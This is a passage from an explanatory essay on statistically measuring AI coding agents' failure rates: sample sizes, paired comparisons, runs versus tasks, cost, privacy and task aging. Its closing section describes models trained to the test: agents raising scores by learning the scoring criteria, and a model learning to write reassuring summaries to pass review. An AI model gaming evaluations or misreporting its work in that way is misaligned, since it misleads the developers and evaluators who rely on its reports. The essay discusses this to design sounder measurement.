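The factor 7.85 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance). For a fall from 10% to 5%, the formula gives 432 tasks. The table uses a slightly more exact version, which gives 435.

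| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 906 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,320 |

Each halving of an agent's failure rate takes more tasks to detect than the last. A company can confirm with 82 tasks that an unreliable agent's failure rate has halved, but it would need thousands to confirm the same for a reliable one.

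These numbers hold only if tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than an independent task would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ignoring this can make a result look three times as precise as it is. If the company takes ten tasks from each project, and results within a project correlate at 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 825 instead of 435. It would do better to take two or three tasks from each of many projects.

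The company can reduce the number of tasks it needs by giving both models the same ones, because luck in the choice of tasks then affects both. Suppose that, of all the tasks, the new model completes 7% that the old one failed and fails 2% that the old one completed. The failure rate still falls by five points, but by Miller's formula for paired comparisons, the company now needs only about 275 tasks.

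The saving depends on how similar the models are. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced acceptable work on 33 of 95 tasks. Ehrenberg reports that all three succeeded on only 13 tasks and at least one succeeded on 55, which implies that each pair shared 19 successes on average. That much overlap would cut the number of tasks needed by about a third. But a developer who switched between two of these models, despite their identical scores, would on average see 14 tasks start working and 14 others stop.

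A perfect record on 300 independent tasks is decent evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. An agent with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing them all. If the agent failed once, the company would need about 475 tasks in total for equally strong evidence.

Good agents will often miss this standard through bad luck. An agent that fails once in 200 tasks on average has a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct work would produce about three false failures in 300 tasks, so someone has to recheck every failure by hand. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% means it failed four of 642 tasks, and a few faulty tests could account for all four failures.

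### More tasks or more runs

With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

variance = B/T + W/(TK)

B is the variance between tasks, which is large if an agent finds some tasks much easier than others. W is the average variance within a task, which is large if repeated runs often give different results. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

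The table compares three ways to test a hypothetical agent that succeeds 90% of the time, with B = 0.06 and W = 0.03.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.7 points |

Four extra runs per task barely reduce the standard error, because they average out only the variation within tasks. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error on 400 tasks couldn't fall below 1.2 points. Using the same 2,000 runs to cover more tasks reduces the error from variation both within and between tasks.

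SWE-rebench's published margins appear to leave out the variation between tasks. Opus 4.6 has a listed standard error of 0.66 points, based on five runs. But it solved 34 of the 57 tasks in every run and failed 17 in every run. If we treat the 57 tasks as a sample of all the issues the model might face, the standard error is about six points, while the first 20 entries on the leaderboard span only 7.3 points. SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a set of 110 tasks from March to May.

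Repeated runs are more valuable when comparing two models on the same tasks. If the same tasks are hard for both models, most of the variation between tasks cancels out, and randomness between runs accounts for more of the remaining variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually exceeded the variation between tasks in these comparisons.

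Suppose two models each have the B and W above, and their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8. On 400 tasks, going from one run to five cuts the standard error of the difference between them from 1.4 points to 0.9. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Miller's example contains a slip, since its assumptions give a variance of 1/12 between questions instead of 1/9. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

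For a fixed number of runs, more tasks still give a more precise average. But new tasks cost more than new runs, because somebody has to prepare and check them. If preparing a task costs c_T and running and judging it once costs c_R, the most economical number of runs per task is

K = √[(W / B) × (c_T / c_R)]

With the values above, if a task takes two hours to prepare and each result takes ten minutes to judge, the best choice is two or three runs per task. If the tests are fully automatic and a run takes a hundredth of the effort of preparing a task, the best choice is about seven. The formula applies to measuring one model. In the paired comparison, with the same hundredfold difference in effort, the best number would be about 11 runs of each model per task.

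The company needs at least two runs on some tasks, because a single run can't show how often an agent repeats a success. More runs are worthwhile for important tasks, such as a report the company produces every week. Ranking similar agents on a single job takes far more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate roughly 39 to 113 per agent for the differences they observed.

### What each explanation predicts

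These measurements can separate several explanations for why developers report frequent failures while scores rise.

| Explanation | Success on fresh tasks | Chance of repeating a success | Failures found only by audit | Failures each developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gains are illusory | Flat, while public scores rise | Flat | Steady | Steady if use is steady |
| Gains are real but use has grown | Rises in every difficulty group | Steady or rising | Steady or falling per 100 tasks | Steady or rising, because developers delegate more or harder work |
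| Ability has outrun consistency | Average rises | Flat or falling | No clear prediction | Fewer per 100 tasks, but spread over more kinds of task |
| Failures have become harder to see | Rises at first review, but less after an audit | No clear prediction | Rising per 100 tasks | Fewer at first, with more discovered weeks later |

The third row is easy to miss in an average. Suppose an agent always completed 70 of 100 tasks last year and never completed the other 30. This year it always completes 60 and completes each of the other 40 half the time. Its average success rate has risen from 70% to 80%, but its pass^2 is still 70%. Ten tasks that used to work every time now fail half the time, and their owners would have good reason to say the agent had got worse.

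For the last row, the audit has to be equally thorough each year. A better audit would find more hidden failures even if agents produced no more of them. The specialist should therefore examine some of last year's stored results along with this year's, without knowing which are which.

More than one row could be true at once, and which rows are true may differ between groups of tasks. For example, an agent could be improving steadily on hour-long jobs while careless mistakes keep its failure rate on five-minute jobs unchanged. The company should therefore report each group separately and include enough small tasks to draw conclusions from that group alone.

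### Cost and privacy

A workable version might have 450 frozen tasks and add 150 fresh ones each quarter. One quarter's fresh tasks would be too few to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but three quarters' worth would be enough. Each quarter, the company would run a new model and the current product on all 600 tasks and the old model on the 150 fresh ones, for 1,350 runs.

Judging takes 225 hours at ten minutes per judgment. Preparing the fresh tasks might take another 300 hours at two hours per task, about what Dan and colleagues' engineers spent on each suspect task. Together, this work would occupy roughly one full-time engineer, not counting any audits or repeated runs. The runs could cost from $1,500, at Opus 4.6's price on SWE-rebench, to $60,000, at Fable 5.2's price for maximum effort on FrontierCode.

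That is too much for a small team, which could share an evaluation with similar companies or settle for detecting only large changes. Experiments on live users don't require rebuilding tasks, but Jha and colleagues note that they take weeks to give a clear result and can expose developers to a worse product. Running a new agent in the background avoids that risk but gives results that nobody can reproduce.

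Real requests also contain private code, customer details and a record of how individual employees work. The company should remove names and secrets, and promise not to use the logs to assess staff. Otherwise developers may write their requests to impress whoever reads the logs. Testing a hosted model sends the tasks to the company that makes it, so the frozen set stays private only if the contract forbids training on it.

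Keeping the tasks private makes the results harder for outsiders to trust. Jha and colleagues can't release Harvest because it contains Meta's code, so they published their method instead. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), whose tasks come from experts, makes some of those tasks public. A company could also let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of its tasks and judgments.

### Tasks that age and models trained to the test

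Frozen tasks eventually become unusable. At Meta, some programming tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and as the code changes, more and more of the old fixes can't be removed cleanly, so Jha and colleagues replace their tasks regularly. A smaller company can save a complete copy of the code and tools when a developer makes the request, which is easier than rebuilding them later. Shi and colleagues used AI agents to reconstruct each project from the session's records, and human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructions.

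Tasks can also become too easy to rank the best models. Evaluators who want a ranking replace them, as Dan and colleagues partly did by adding a harder set of 51 tasks. A company that wants to know how often routine work fails should keep its easy tasks and add more of them, because measuring a smaller failure rate takes a larger sample.

Model developers may also train models to score well on the measure once it matters to customers. Shi and colleagues gave agents feedback based on the scoring criteria, let them revise their work, and rescored it under the same criteria. Scores rose by 10 points on average and by 19 for one agent. Some of that was probably real improvement, since the feedback pointed out genuine faults. But the experiment also shows how much a score can rise when an agent is given information about the scoring criteria.

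Training on the criteria can do harm because they never quite capture everything developers want. A model that learns to satisfy a ten-minute review may learn to write reassuring summaries along with better code. The company can keep some criteria private and change its judges from time to time, having the new judges rescore old work. It should also check after three or six months which accepted changes needed repair. That result is much harder to fake, though by then the company may already be using the model's successor.
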